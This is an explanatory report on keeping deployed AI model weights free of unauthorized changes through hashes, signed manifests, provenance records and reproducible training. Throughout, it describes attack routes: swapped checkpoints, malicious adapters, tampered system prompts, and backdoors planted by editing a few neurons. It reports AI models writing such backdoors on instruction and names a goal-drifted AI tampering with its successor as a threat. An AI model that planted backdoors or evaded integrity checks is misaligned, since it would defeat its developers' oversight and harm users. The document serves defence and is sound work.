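# Protecting deployed AI models from unauthorized changes: signed weights, change logs, multi-party approval and hardware attestation

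## What can change in a deployed model and who can change it

A deployed AI model is one that people or programs can send requests to through a chat product, a company's internal tools or a programming interface. Its responses depend mainly on its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. Companies keep weights in ordinary files. Anyone with permission to write to those files, or to the machines that load them, can alter or replace the weights, and the product's users would have no direct way of knowing.

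Security engineers say a model has integrity when nobody has changed it, or the systems around it, secretly or without authorization. Most safeguards come from ordinary software, where firms have signed programs and logged changes for decades, but they carry over to AI imperfectly. A reviewer can read a changed line of code and ask what it is for, whereas a changed weight is one number among billions or trillions and means nothing to a human on its own.

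### The path from training to a reply

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the training system periodically saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint. When the developers are satisfied with a checkpoint, they move it to long-term storage as the candidate for release.

The worked figures from here on are for a single imaginary model. It has one trillion weights (also called parameters) at 2 bytes each, so its checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes. The company splits the checkpoint into 400 files of 5 gigabytes, and 200 machines serve the model, each holding a full copy in its processors' memory. Some real models are this large or larger. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page lists one trillion parameters for an openly downloadable Chinese model, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion for its successor.

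The next step is to store the weights in a smaller format, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. Kimi K3 uses about 4 bits per weight, so the whole model needs roughly 1.4 terabytes, less than the imaginary model's 2 terabytes even though it has almost three times as many weights. Kimi K3's developers prepared the model for this format during its later training, but many companies convert a finished checkpoint with a program that rounds every weight to the nearest value the smaller format allows. At 4 bits, the imaginary checkpoint would shrink to about half a terabyte.

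A serving program on each machine then reads the files into processor memory, where the weights may stay for days or weeks. When a request arrives, a router picks a machine. That machine's serving program puts the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which users normally do not see) in front of the user's text, runs the calculation and sends back the reply.

Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, are useful at every step of this path. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. The hash function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file, so 400 hashes, totalling less than 13 kilobytes, are enough to check all 2 terabytes of the imaginary model for changes. But the check requires a trustworthy copy of the correct hashes, and an intruder who can replace a file can often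 replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature protects against this. The person who approves the checkpoint uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the list of hashes, and anyone with the matching public key can then check who approved the files and that they are unaltered. A valid signature is not evidence that the model behaves well or that the key holder was honest.

Both tools can check the weights only once a checkpoint is final. During training the weights change at every step, so there is no stable value to compare them with.

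### Eight places to make a change

| Point of change | What someone alters | Would comparing the 400 stored files with their approved hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | No: the files are exactly what training produced |
| Stored checkpoint | Some or all of the 400 files | Yes, if the check comes after the change and before loading |
| Converted copy | The smaller files, or the program that makes them | No: the converted files need approved hashes of their own |
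| Adapter | A small add-on set of weights | No: each adapter needs its own approved hash |
| Processor memory | The weights on a running machine | No: someone has to check the memory itself |
| System prompt | The standing instructions | No |
| Serving code | The program that runs the weights, and its settings | No |
| Routing | Which machine or model answers a request | No |

The stored checkpoint is the obvious target and the one that hashes protect best. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who substitutes altered weights under the correct label, either in a model registry or during download. It also lists a developer who accidentally deploys the wrong version, such as one that never had safety training. Comparing hashes catches both, and the accident is presumably more common.

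Converting a model's weights to lower precision weakens the protection that signing provides. Rounding changes nearly every stored value, so the converted files' hashes don't match those of the approved checkpoint. If a company signs only the 2-terabyte original but serves the half-terabyte copy, the signature doesn't cover the files it runs. Either the converted files need separate approval or the conversion must be repeatable, so that a second party can run it again and get identical files.

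Adapters can change what a model computes without changing its stored weight files. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), supplies two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product the server adds to a weight matrix *W*, so the model computes with *W* + *AB*. If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *A* is *d* by *r* and *B* is *r* by *k*, with *r* often as low as 16, which keeps the adapter small. Red Hat (2026), a software company that sells a platform for running models, reproduced an attack using an adapter of about 35 megabytes on a model of about 1 gigabyte, and complained that nobody scans or signs such files before using them. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but the weakness is real. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, a manual page for a popular open-source serving program, explains how to load an adapter on a running server with one web request, and how to replace an adapter while keeping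 its name. Customers who request "my-adapter" then get different weights under the same name. The manual warns that loading adapters at runtime is a security risk and should not be done in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The feature is off unless an operator enables it.

Whole models can also be replaced while the serving programs keep running. According to PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page, the tool replaces the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model on thousands of processors in about 20 seconds. It was built for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the weights must be updated constantly. An attacker could use a similar tool for a model swap, which means replacing the approved weights with a different set prepared elsewhere. With comparable equipment, the swap would take well under a minute on all 200 machines, and the 400 files in storage would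 still match their hashes. Memory also has physical weak points. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that cripples a language model by flipping a single bit.

Some of the best documented unauthorized changes to a commercial chatbot were made to its prompt, not its weights. In February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted a co-founder of xAI, Grok's developer, who said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Three months later, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorized modification and said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. In a statement that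 VentureBeat reprinted at length, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Users had found the February instruction themselves because they could read the prompt.

Authorized changes can go wrong in the same places, and these failures give some idea of how hard it is to notice a quiet change. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an instruction meant to make its coding assistant less wordy had hurt the quality of the code, and it withdrew the instruction after four days. Two earlier changes had also made the assistant worse. Anthropic lowered the model's default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed this on April 7, and it shipped faulty caching code in late March and fixed it on April 10. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced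 the problems. The Decoder noted that customers who reached the models through the programming interface saw no effect, which suggests that the weights did not change.

Routing errors can be just as hard to notice. InfoQ (2025) described three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in the summer of 2025, one of which misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A saboteur could misroute requests deliberately, leaving the 200 approved machines unchanged and sending chosen customers' requests to a 201st with different weights. The saboteur could also make changes on an approved machine. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for verifying a model's calculations, assumes an adversary who controls a serving machine and can tamper with prompts, weights or intermediate results.

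A check on weights covers one of the table's eight rows, and three more (the converted copy, the adapter and the copy in memory) if the company extends the check to them. The other four need different controls, so signing the weights is not enough. The weights still need protection, since a change there can be much harder to find by inspection than a bad line in a prompt.

### Why integrity is a different problem from secrecy

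Public discussion of securing weights has mostly concerned theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the standard division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companies protect availability without being prompted because outages cost them money. The RAND Corporation's report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides a detailed framework for confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework for integrity that maps the threats or defines levels of protection.

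Theft and sabotage need different defences because they involve moving different amounts of data in different directions. To steal the imaginary model, someone has to move 2 terabytes out of the building, which takes about four and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection. The company can cap outgoing traffic and raise an alarm at large transfers. A saboteur may not need to send anything out. A new system prompt is a few lines of text, an adapter may be tens of megabytes, and someone with access to the company's own training machines can prepare a complete replacement model without moving any data into or out of the company.

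A useful change to a model can be very small. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter with only 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in all, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with over seven billion weights. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from how they measured the starting score, because a second table gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same problems. But that table also shows the average over six mathematics tests rising from 40.3% to 50.1% with the same 13 numbers. The numbers steer fixed random matrices that shift a great many weights at once, so a hash of the merged model would change. However, because the recipe for expanding the numbers is public, somebody making the change would only need to bring in the 26 bytes. The result also depended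 on reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on worked examples, with an adapter of the same size, reached only 83% on GSM8K.

A company can limit the access needed to sabotage a model to a much smaller group than the access needed to steal it. Theft requires permission to read the weights, which many researchers have for good reasons, while sabotage requires permission to change something that customers will use. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centres, said in a May 2025 talk that some developers' staff still had weights on their laptops (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). That is alarming for secrecy, but it threatens integrity only if someone can deploy from the laptop. Sabotage, unlike theft, can also be reversed if somebody notices it and has kept a copy they can trust.

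Thiergart takes sabotage seriously because a rival country that has caught up in AI has little left to steal, but has a growing reason to slow the other side down as AI systems take over more of AI research. The rival might do this through damage too gradual to notice.

### Who would do it, and what they would want

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by purpose. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. They regard this as fairly easy to detect, because developers measure performance all the time. In model subversion, the attacker makes the model work for someone else. The mildest form they describe is a systematic political bias, which shows up whenever a tester asks enough political questions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that is activated by a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt, and it can go unnoticed in every test that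 lacks the trigger. They rank secret loyalty as the worst form, where the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. They did not think the models of early 2026 were capable of this, but expected that later ones might be.

They consider poisoned training data the main route of attack and model swaps a serious second one, which they would counter with signed checkpoints and a record of where each came from. They also worry about system prompt swaps, partly because a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that triggers a backdoor already in the weights. They give direct tampering with individual weights a lower priority because, they argue, it leaves clear traces. Weights set to zero are visible in the file, and random noise makes the model's error rate jump compared with the values logged during training.

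That last judgement still holds for crude damage, but in the autumn of 2026 researchers showed that general-purpose AI models can edit weights deliberately. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, describes how a group at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of a small language model, and Astra raised the model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1% by altering 0.016% of them. Kundu repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%, in ten experiments that cost $83.38 in total. These edits mostly repaired one fault, a habit of looping until the model ran out of space. About a third of Kundu's gain came from a change in how randomly the model picks its words, and a second model that rarely looped did not improve. A saboteur could use the same skill. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, had GPT-6 Astra hide a triggered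 behaviour in a half-billion-parameter model by changing 0.02% of its weights, which hardly affected accuracy on ordinary inputs. Of the five AI models they tried, only Astra managed this on all three of their targets. Nobody has shown such editing on a model with anything near a trillion weights. The tasks in *WeightBench* (2026), a test suite for this kind of editing, stop at seven billion, and according to its introduction, an edit can damage unrelated abilities. Still, someone who wants to alter a model's behaviour may soon need only write access, without a training run or much expertise. Hashes remain a good way to detect such edits, since altering even one weight makes the file fail the comparison.

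Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely because they have large budgets, undisclosed software flaws to exploit and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. The main deterrent for nation-states is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. They rate insiders, including executives, as moderately likely attackers, since insiders have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, though they risk prosecution. They also rate terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, but mostly by crude means such as planting text in public datasets, and with less chance of success. The fourth kind is an AI system whose goals have drifted from its developer's and which tampers with its successor. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware.

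These rankings are two people's judgement rather than a count of incidents, and the recorded cases don't fit them well. The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 was, by the company's account, trying to help, but a well-meaning employee has the same permissions as a spy. The categories also overlap, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee or steal one's password and look like that employee to the company's systems. For someone designing safeguards, an attacker's access matters more than their motive. The useful category is therefore the insider in a broad sense, meaning a person, or an AI agent given a person's permissions, with legitimate access to the systems involved.

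The AI agent belongs in that definition for practical reasons. Thiergart argued in 2025 that data centres should treat the models inside them as a new type of insider that may act with more autonomy than existing insider programmes were designed for. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 probably lacked the intelligence and awareness of their situation to carry out such an attack on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues' experiment did not test whether a model would do so, because Astra was following instructions, but it did show that an agent with write access to a checkpoint can know what to write.

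## Signing a checkpoint and checking it before use

A company can catch even the smallest edits to a stored checkpoint by signing the list of its files' hashes once and checking the files against that list each time a machine loads them. How well this works depends mostly on who can use the signing key and what a machine does when the check fails.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard procedure for signing a model and checking it before use, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June 2025. By then NVIDIA had been signing the new models in its public catalogue this way for about three months, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

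### From 400 files to one signature

The signing program first computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, for example with SHA-256. It can cut a very large file into pieces and hash them separately. The imaginary model's folder holds the 400 weight files and a few small ones, such as the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads). The small files need hashing too, because a changed configuration can alter the model's replies even when all 400 weight files stay the same.

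The program then writes each file's path next to its hash. This list is the manifest, and one signature covers all of it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, users could mix and match them. Someone could combine 399 files from the June release with one from March, and all 400 signatures would be valid although nobody had approved that combination.

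Next, the program puts the manifest into a statement that follows in-toto, an existing format for claims about software. It signs the statement with the private key, so that in effect the signer vouches for files with these paths and hashes. It then puts the statement and signature in an envelope and adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. All this goes into one small file, named model.sig by default, which the company publishes beside the model without changing the weight files. CoSAI preferred a separate file because storing the signature inside the model would mean adapting every model format in use.

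Before loading the model, a machine checks the signature against the key or identity it expects. It then hashes the files on its disk and compares the results with the manifest. This second step is necessary because a valid signature proves only that someone approved the manifest, not that the files still match it. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting a single configuration file from a signed model made the check fail.

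The check skips some files in the folder. The software that carries out these steps ignores files belonging to Git (a system for tracking versions) by default, according to its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide to checking the company's Granite models, has users exclude two Git paths explicitly. An exclusion is harmless as long as the serving program never reads the excluded file. A company should still decide in advance which files to exclude and not leave the choice to whoever runs the check.

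OpenSSF recommends checking a model when someone uploads it to a model store, selects it for deployment or uses it as an input to another model. CoSAI would ideally add a check immediately before the machine loads the files from disk into memory. This last check matters most against an insider, because if someone alters a checkpoint in storage after it has passed the earlier checks, only a check at loading time will catch the change before it reaches customers.

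The software is usable but still at an early stage. Its October 2025 release was labeled "alpha", and in July 2026 OpenSSF was still inviting volunteers to help unify the signature formats, in its podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). Until the formats are unified, a company that takes models from several suppliers may need more than one program to check their signatures.

### Who could misuse the signing key

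Anyone who can use the signing key can sign a replacement model that all 200 machines will accept. The OMS software works with several kinds of key, which differ in who could misuse them.

| Kind of key | What the signer uses | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | A private key stored on disk | Anyone who can copy the file, from anywhere, until the company replaces the key |
| Hardware module | A device that signs without releasing the key | Anyone who can reach the device and has its PIN, for as long as they have that access |
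| Company certificate | A private key, plus a certificate from the company's own certificate authority | Anyone with the key, and anyone who can get the authority to issue a certificate in the signer's name |
| Short-lived certificate | A login, or the identity of an automated job | Anyone who takes over the account or can change the job, and whoever runs the login service or issues the certificates |

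A hardware module protects a signing key against copying better than against misuse. An employee with access to the signing machine can still have the device sign a manifest for the wrong model, because the device can't check whether the model is the right one. The OMS software can also read the device's PIN from a file, in which case anyone who can read that file and reach the device can sign.

With a company certificate, the serving machines trust the company's certificate authority instead of one particular key. The company can then give a signer a new key without changing anything on the 200 machines. However, the authority's administrators could also approve a bad model. A company can combine the two methods by keeping the certificate's private key in a hardware module.

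Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for a long-lived signing key that someone could steal. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that is tied to that login and valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the company can look for signatures it did not make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this approach as the default for models.

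An automated job can sign in the same way under its own identity. On GitHub, that identity consists of the path to the file that defines the job and the branch the file is on. Anyone who can change that file on that branch can therefore get a malicious checkpoint signed under the approved identity. More people may well be able to do this than would have held a key, so a company that adopts Sigstore should count them before concluding that it has reduced the risk.

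The imaginary company could sensibly have the training job sign each finished checkpoint with a short-lived certificate, and use a hardware key to sign the checkpoint that goes to customers. It can also split the hardware key among several people so that none of them can sign alone.

### How long the check takes

At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing the 2-terabyte checkpoint in one stream takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Sixteen streams, each hashing 25 of the 400 files, would finish in 62.5 seconds. That assumes sixteen free processor cores and storage that can deliver 32 gigabytes per second. Slower storage would limit the hashing speed. The machine has to read the files anyway to load the model, so a program that hashes the data on its way into memory may add little to the loading time.

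Real speeds vary a good deal around that 2 gigabytes per second. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that checking 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes in sequence would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds for the 8.6-gigabyte model GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a single stream would need about an hour and 40 minutes for the imaginary checkpoint.

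Both pairs of researchers moved the hashing from the central processor (CPU) to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, but an ordinary hash function can't use this parallelism because each step depends on the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi therefore use a Merkle tree. Their program cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. For GPT2-XL, that means about a million blocks and some twenty rounds of pairing.

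The fastest version of their design hashes the weights in place in GPU memory. It beat the other versions in most tests and ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for the hash function SHA-3. For SHA-256, which many modern CPUs have special instructions to speed up, the gains across all versions ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test GPU and reached 52 times for GPT2-XL on the A100, a data-centre GPU. The fastest version needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. These figures are encouraging, but GPT2-XL was the largest model they tested, and the imaginary model has over 600 times as many weights.

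Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, report that their design cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They also wanted to prevent time-of-check to time-of-use attacks, in which an attacker with access to the memory or the connection alters the weights after the CPU checks them but before the GPU uses them. Hashing the weights on the GPU, where the model will run, leaves less opportunity for such changes.

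The sample loading program in Spoczynski and Melara's paper opens the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone could replace the file between the two reads. A program for real use should read the file once and load the same bytes it checked.

### Why testing the model's behaviour is no substitute

If the check takes several minutes at every restart, someone will be tempted to replace it with a quick test, such as asking the loaded model a few hundred questions and comparing its score with the expected one. That test would catch crude damage or the wrong version of a model, but it would probably miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

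A tester can't try every possible trigger. There are about 3.7 million billion ten-character strings of lowercase letters and digits, and sending a million of them every second would take more than a century. Real triggers can be longer, and the tester doesn't know the length. A mismatched hash means that the file has changed, but a small drop in ordinary test scores doesn't prove this, because those scores vary a little from run to run.

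Banerjee and Aarne argued that direct tampering leaves clear traces, but their argument concerned crude damage. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported a much more careful kind of tampering in *Lazare, veni foras*. They gave three openly available models a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons in each. A neuron here is a small unit of the network with its own set of weights, and the smallest of the three models has more than 12,000 of them in the layer concerned. When the trigger appeared, the edited model produced a command of the attacker's choosing, which is dangerous if the model is an agent that can run commands on someone's computer. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, had found the central idea on its own in February.

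The edited Nemotron-Terminal-8B predicted the attacker's full command in at least 98.8% of the recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 that lacked it. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the best reported figure for the same kind of trigger was 83.7%. Both results come from recorded sessions, and Zeng and colleagues note that they still need to test triggered models that act freely.

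Ordinary benchmarks showed little difference between the original Qwen model and two edited copies. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original scored 61.7% and the copies scored 57.5% and 60.4%. On the 2026 problems, all three scored between 65% and 66%. On 88 computer tasks, the original completed 41 and each copy completed 37, a gap that chance could explain because each model had only one attempt per task. Banerjee and Aarne would look for a jump in error, but that would also be tiny. In the most careful edits of Nemotron, predictions on ordinary text shifted so little that the loss, the error measure that developers log during training, would rise by only about 0.002 on text the original model had written.

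The edits did leave traces in the weights, which partly supports Banerjee and Aarne. With help from AI models, Zeng and colleagues built a scanner that looks for neurons with unusual weights and needs no clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Asking a leading AI model to inspect a checkpoint directly was less reliable. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints but gave no verdict on nearly all the clean ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 classified 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints as clean.

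Even at its tested accuracy, the scanner would be hard to use as a routine check. If one checkpoint in a thousand had such an edit, scanning a thousand would produce about 97 false alarms and probably one correct detection. The edited checkpoints in the test were all made by applying the same method to three models, so the scanner might do worse against a different kind of edit. Resilience Media (2026) described a research programme in which outside teams searched for hidden behaviour in large sets of clean and compromised models. The programme found that analysing weights became less effective as models grew larger and more complex.

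A hash comparison detects an edit to seven neurons as reliably as it detects a replaced model, with practically no false alarms. It needs a trusted original, however, so scanning is most useful where none exists, as with a model downloaded from a stranger or a new checkpoint that nobody has signed yet. Zeng and colleagues also warn developers about their own employees who can change the weights before deployment. Whether a signature protects against those employees depends on when the checkpoint is signed.

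### When a signed model is still the wrong model

A failed check protects customers only if it stops the machine from serving the model. The OMS signature is a separate file, so a serving program that doesn't support it will still load an altered model. IBM's guide has users install the checking software and run the command themselves. An operator who worries about outages may set the check to write a warning and continue, which leaves an altered model in service until somebody reads the warning. Spoczynski and Melara's sample program refuses to load a model that fails. But if the person running it supplies no signers' keys, it marks any file as verified without comparing the hash with anything. By default, a program should refuse to load a model if the key or signature is missing, as well as if it is bad.

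The machine also has to check who signed, because anybody with a Google account can use Sigstore to make a valid signature on any model. IBM's guide therefore gives the exact address that should appear as the signer of a Granite model. The company should keep the expected signer's name, or the public key, where people who can change the model files cannot change it.

The files in a converted copy of a model don't match the signed manifest, so an engineer in a hurry may switch off the check. CoSAI proposes signing the model again after every step that alters it, including fine-tuning and conversion to lower precision. The conversion job would check the signature on the original, make the smaller files and sign them under its own identity. Spoczynski and Melara point out that some companies run thousands of variants, each needing its own hashes and signature, so in practice the signing has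 to be automatic. Automatic signing makes the conversion job a good target for an insider, since anything it signs will pass the check.

An attacker can also put back an old version that the company signed. Last year's model may have a weakness that the company has since fixed, but its signature is still valid. Sigstore's signatures are designed to pass even after the short-lived certificate has expired, so that users can check a model at any time. The serving machines therefore need a record of which version is current. PyPI's *rh-model-signing* page, for Red Hat's edition of the software, describes a command that computes one hash for an entire model. The imaginary company could store that hash in its deployment settings and have the machines refuse any model with a different one. Those settings would then need as much protection as the signing key. Companies sometimes have to return to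 an earlier version quickly, and they should require approval for that as they would for any other change.

Theft of a long-lived key is harder to repair. The thief can sign a malicious model on their own machine, and if they copied the key file, the company may never notice. If it does notice, it has to remove the old public key from all 200 machines, install a new one and sign every good model again. Unless an independent service recorded the signing times, the company can't use the dates in old signatures to tell its own from the thief's, because the thief can write any date. Google (2025) gives the burden of managing and replacing keys as a reason to use Sigstore. Short-lived certificates remove most of that burden, though someone with a stolen login can still sign models until somebody locks the account.

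The most serious limitation is that a company can correctly sign a model that is already bad. CoSAI cites the 2020 SolarWinds attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is a better example of this problem, because the intruders slipped malicious code into SolarWinds' build process and the company's own systems then signed the result. Google's post says users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That condition is not enough, because poisoned text from the public internet can enter the training data even when the infrastructure is secure.

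Gan and Ghodsi cite cases such as an intern's sabotage of AI models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a reason to check a model before every use. The check can catch such tampering only if it happens after signing, so CoSAI advises companies to sign as early as possible, at the end of training, and again at publication. If the imaginary company waits a week before signing, anyone with write access has a week to edit the 400 files, and the edited files will then pass the check. Signing within minutes leaves much less time for such edits, but it doesn't protect against someone who changed the training data or code beforehand.

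## Recording how a checkpoint was made

To find out whether somebody tampered with training, a reviewer needs to know where the weights came from. A provenance record is a signed statement of the data, code, settings and earlier checkpoint used to make a new checkpoint. In CoSAI's basic form, it claims that model X came from process P with inputs I, according to identity A. The identity matters because the reviewer is relying on A's word. The signature can't reveal whether A lied, but if the lie is discovered, it proves that A made the claim, and people can stop trusting A.

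### From the released model back to its data

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what the record of a training run should contain. It should give the name, version and hash of every dataset and the rule for sampling from it. It should also include the training scripts, the configuration, the exact version of the code in the company's repository, the software libraries, the type of processor, the random seeds and settings such as the batch size. Finally, it should include the run's start and finish times, and hashes of the training log and output files. The company signs the record together with the checkpoint's own hash, so nobody can attach a good record to a different model.

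Tan and colleagues propose storing some entries, including the seeds, only as hashes. This protects trade secrets, but a reviewer can check such an entry only if the company has kept the original and is willing to show it. Datasets have the same problem, since a reviewer can't learn what was in a deleted dataset from its hash.

Their list has no separate entry for the parent checkpoint, which a record needs because most released models go through several rounds of training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a "chain of trust" in which a model trained from existing weights comes with the proof for those weights too. If each step also gets the new signature that CoSAI recommends, the chain for the imaginary model might look like this:

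| Step | Parent | Other inputs in the record | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random starting weights and their seed | Text datasets, training code, settings | Base checkpoint, 2 terabytes |
| Fine-tuning | Base checkpoint | Example conversations, training code, settings | Release checkpoint, 2 terabytes |
| Conversion | Release checkpoint | Conversion program, target format | 4-bit copy, about half a terabyte |

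A reviewer starts with the hash of the copy that the 200 machines load and finds the record that lists it as the output. That record also contains the parent's hash, which the reviewer traces in the same way, continuing back to the random starting weights. If an engineer trained the release checkpoint for an extra hour before conversion without recording it, the parent hash in the conversion record would match no earlier output, and the reviewer would know that a step was missing. The reviewer couldn't detect an extra hour of training inside the fine-tuning job this way, because the job records only its final result.

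Tan and colleagues propose that software check these records before a model enters training or deployment, and allow, quarantine or block the model based on that check. Their four-page position paper includes a plan for testing the idea but no results yet.

### What SLSA and in-toto guarantee

The software industry already has standards for such records. In-toto provides a format for claims about a file identified by its hash, so training records, conversion records and test results can all take the same form. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how far a reader can trust the system that produces the records.

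SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels above zero. At level 1, a record of the build exists, but anyone could forge it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so later changes to the output are detectable. Forgery may still be easy at this level, and according to the page, level 2 should mainly deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At level 3, the service must also keep jobs from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from user-submitted code. This is the first level designed to prevent tampering during the build, including by insiders.

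At level 2, a researcher at the imaginary company who can submit training jobs could also make a job sign a false record about itself. Level 3 prevents this, but the company still has to trust the administrators of the build service.

In 2023, Google proposed applying SLSA to AI by treating training as a build and datasets as dependencies. It said the standard needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models. It suggested using existing build services only for training that needs no GPUs or similar chips, which excludes large language models. Three years later, Tan and colleagues found that SLSA and Sigstore still largely don't cover where data came from. SLSA has since restored its rules for source code, which help with training scripts but not with datasets.

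Long training runs also don't fit the idea of a build well. A software build usually takes minutes or hours and uses inputs fixed at the start, but a large training run can last months, and engineers may restart it after a crash, skip a bad batch of data or lower the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). Each intervention needs its own signed entry, or the record won't match the run that produced the checkpoint.

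A complete level 3 record shows only how a checkpoint was produced. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating SLSA or in-toto records as automatic proof that a human authorized something or that a system is safe. For example, a record can accurately describe a training run that used poisoned data.

SLSA also accepts evidence from an independent rebuild. For many ordinary programs, a second party can compile the same source code and get an identical file. Rebuilding a large model, however, would cost as much as the original training and would probably produce different weights.

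### Why training has no fixed hash

Because the weights keep changing during training, nobody knows the correct hash for step 50,001 until a computer has run it. The most direct check is to repeat the step from the same weights, data and settings and compare the results.

An honest repeat of a training run may still give slightly different weights, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among many threads and can combine their results in a different order from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences can accumulate.

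Even a tiny difference changes a hash, so the checker has to compare the weights themselves and accept any result that is close enough. A cheater can try to hide a change within that tolerance.

Engineers can avoid the problem by forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) puts the added training time at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion weights on eight GPUs. Larger models often need a single layer's work to be split across several GPUs, and in that setup the existing fixed-order settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes custom software to solve this, but nobody has built it yet.

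### What it costs to save the steps

To repeat a training step, a checker needs the weights and the optimizer state, the extra information the training program uses to decide how to change each weight. A common setup stores about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight used in calculations, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages. One snapshot of the imaginary model is therefore about 14 terabytes, seven times the size of the released checkpoint.

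Jia and colleagues calculate storage as the number of steps divided by the saving interval, times the size of a snapshot. For a run of 100,000 steps, that gives:

| Save a snapshot every | Number of snapshots | Storage | Share of training to repeat when checking one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100,000 | 1.4 exabytes | 0.001% |
| 100 steps | 1,000 | 14 petabytes | 0.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 100 | 1.4 petabytes | 1% |
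| 10,000 steps | 10 | 140 terabytes | 10% |

An exabyte is a million terabytes, so saving every step isn't feasible. Saving every 1,000 steps is affordable for a company that can train such a model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping every step's weights for only 100 steps. This takes 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights and would take 200 terabytes for the imaginary model. Anyone who wants to use a copy has to request it before it is deleted.

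A training run that saves a snapshot every 1,000 steps does not save the 999 versions of the weights in between. An insider who controls the job could add undeclared training examples, temporarily change a setting or edit the weights directly, and then let normal training resume. The next snapshot would contain the effects, and the company would sign it like any other.

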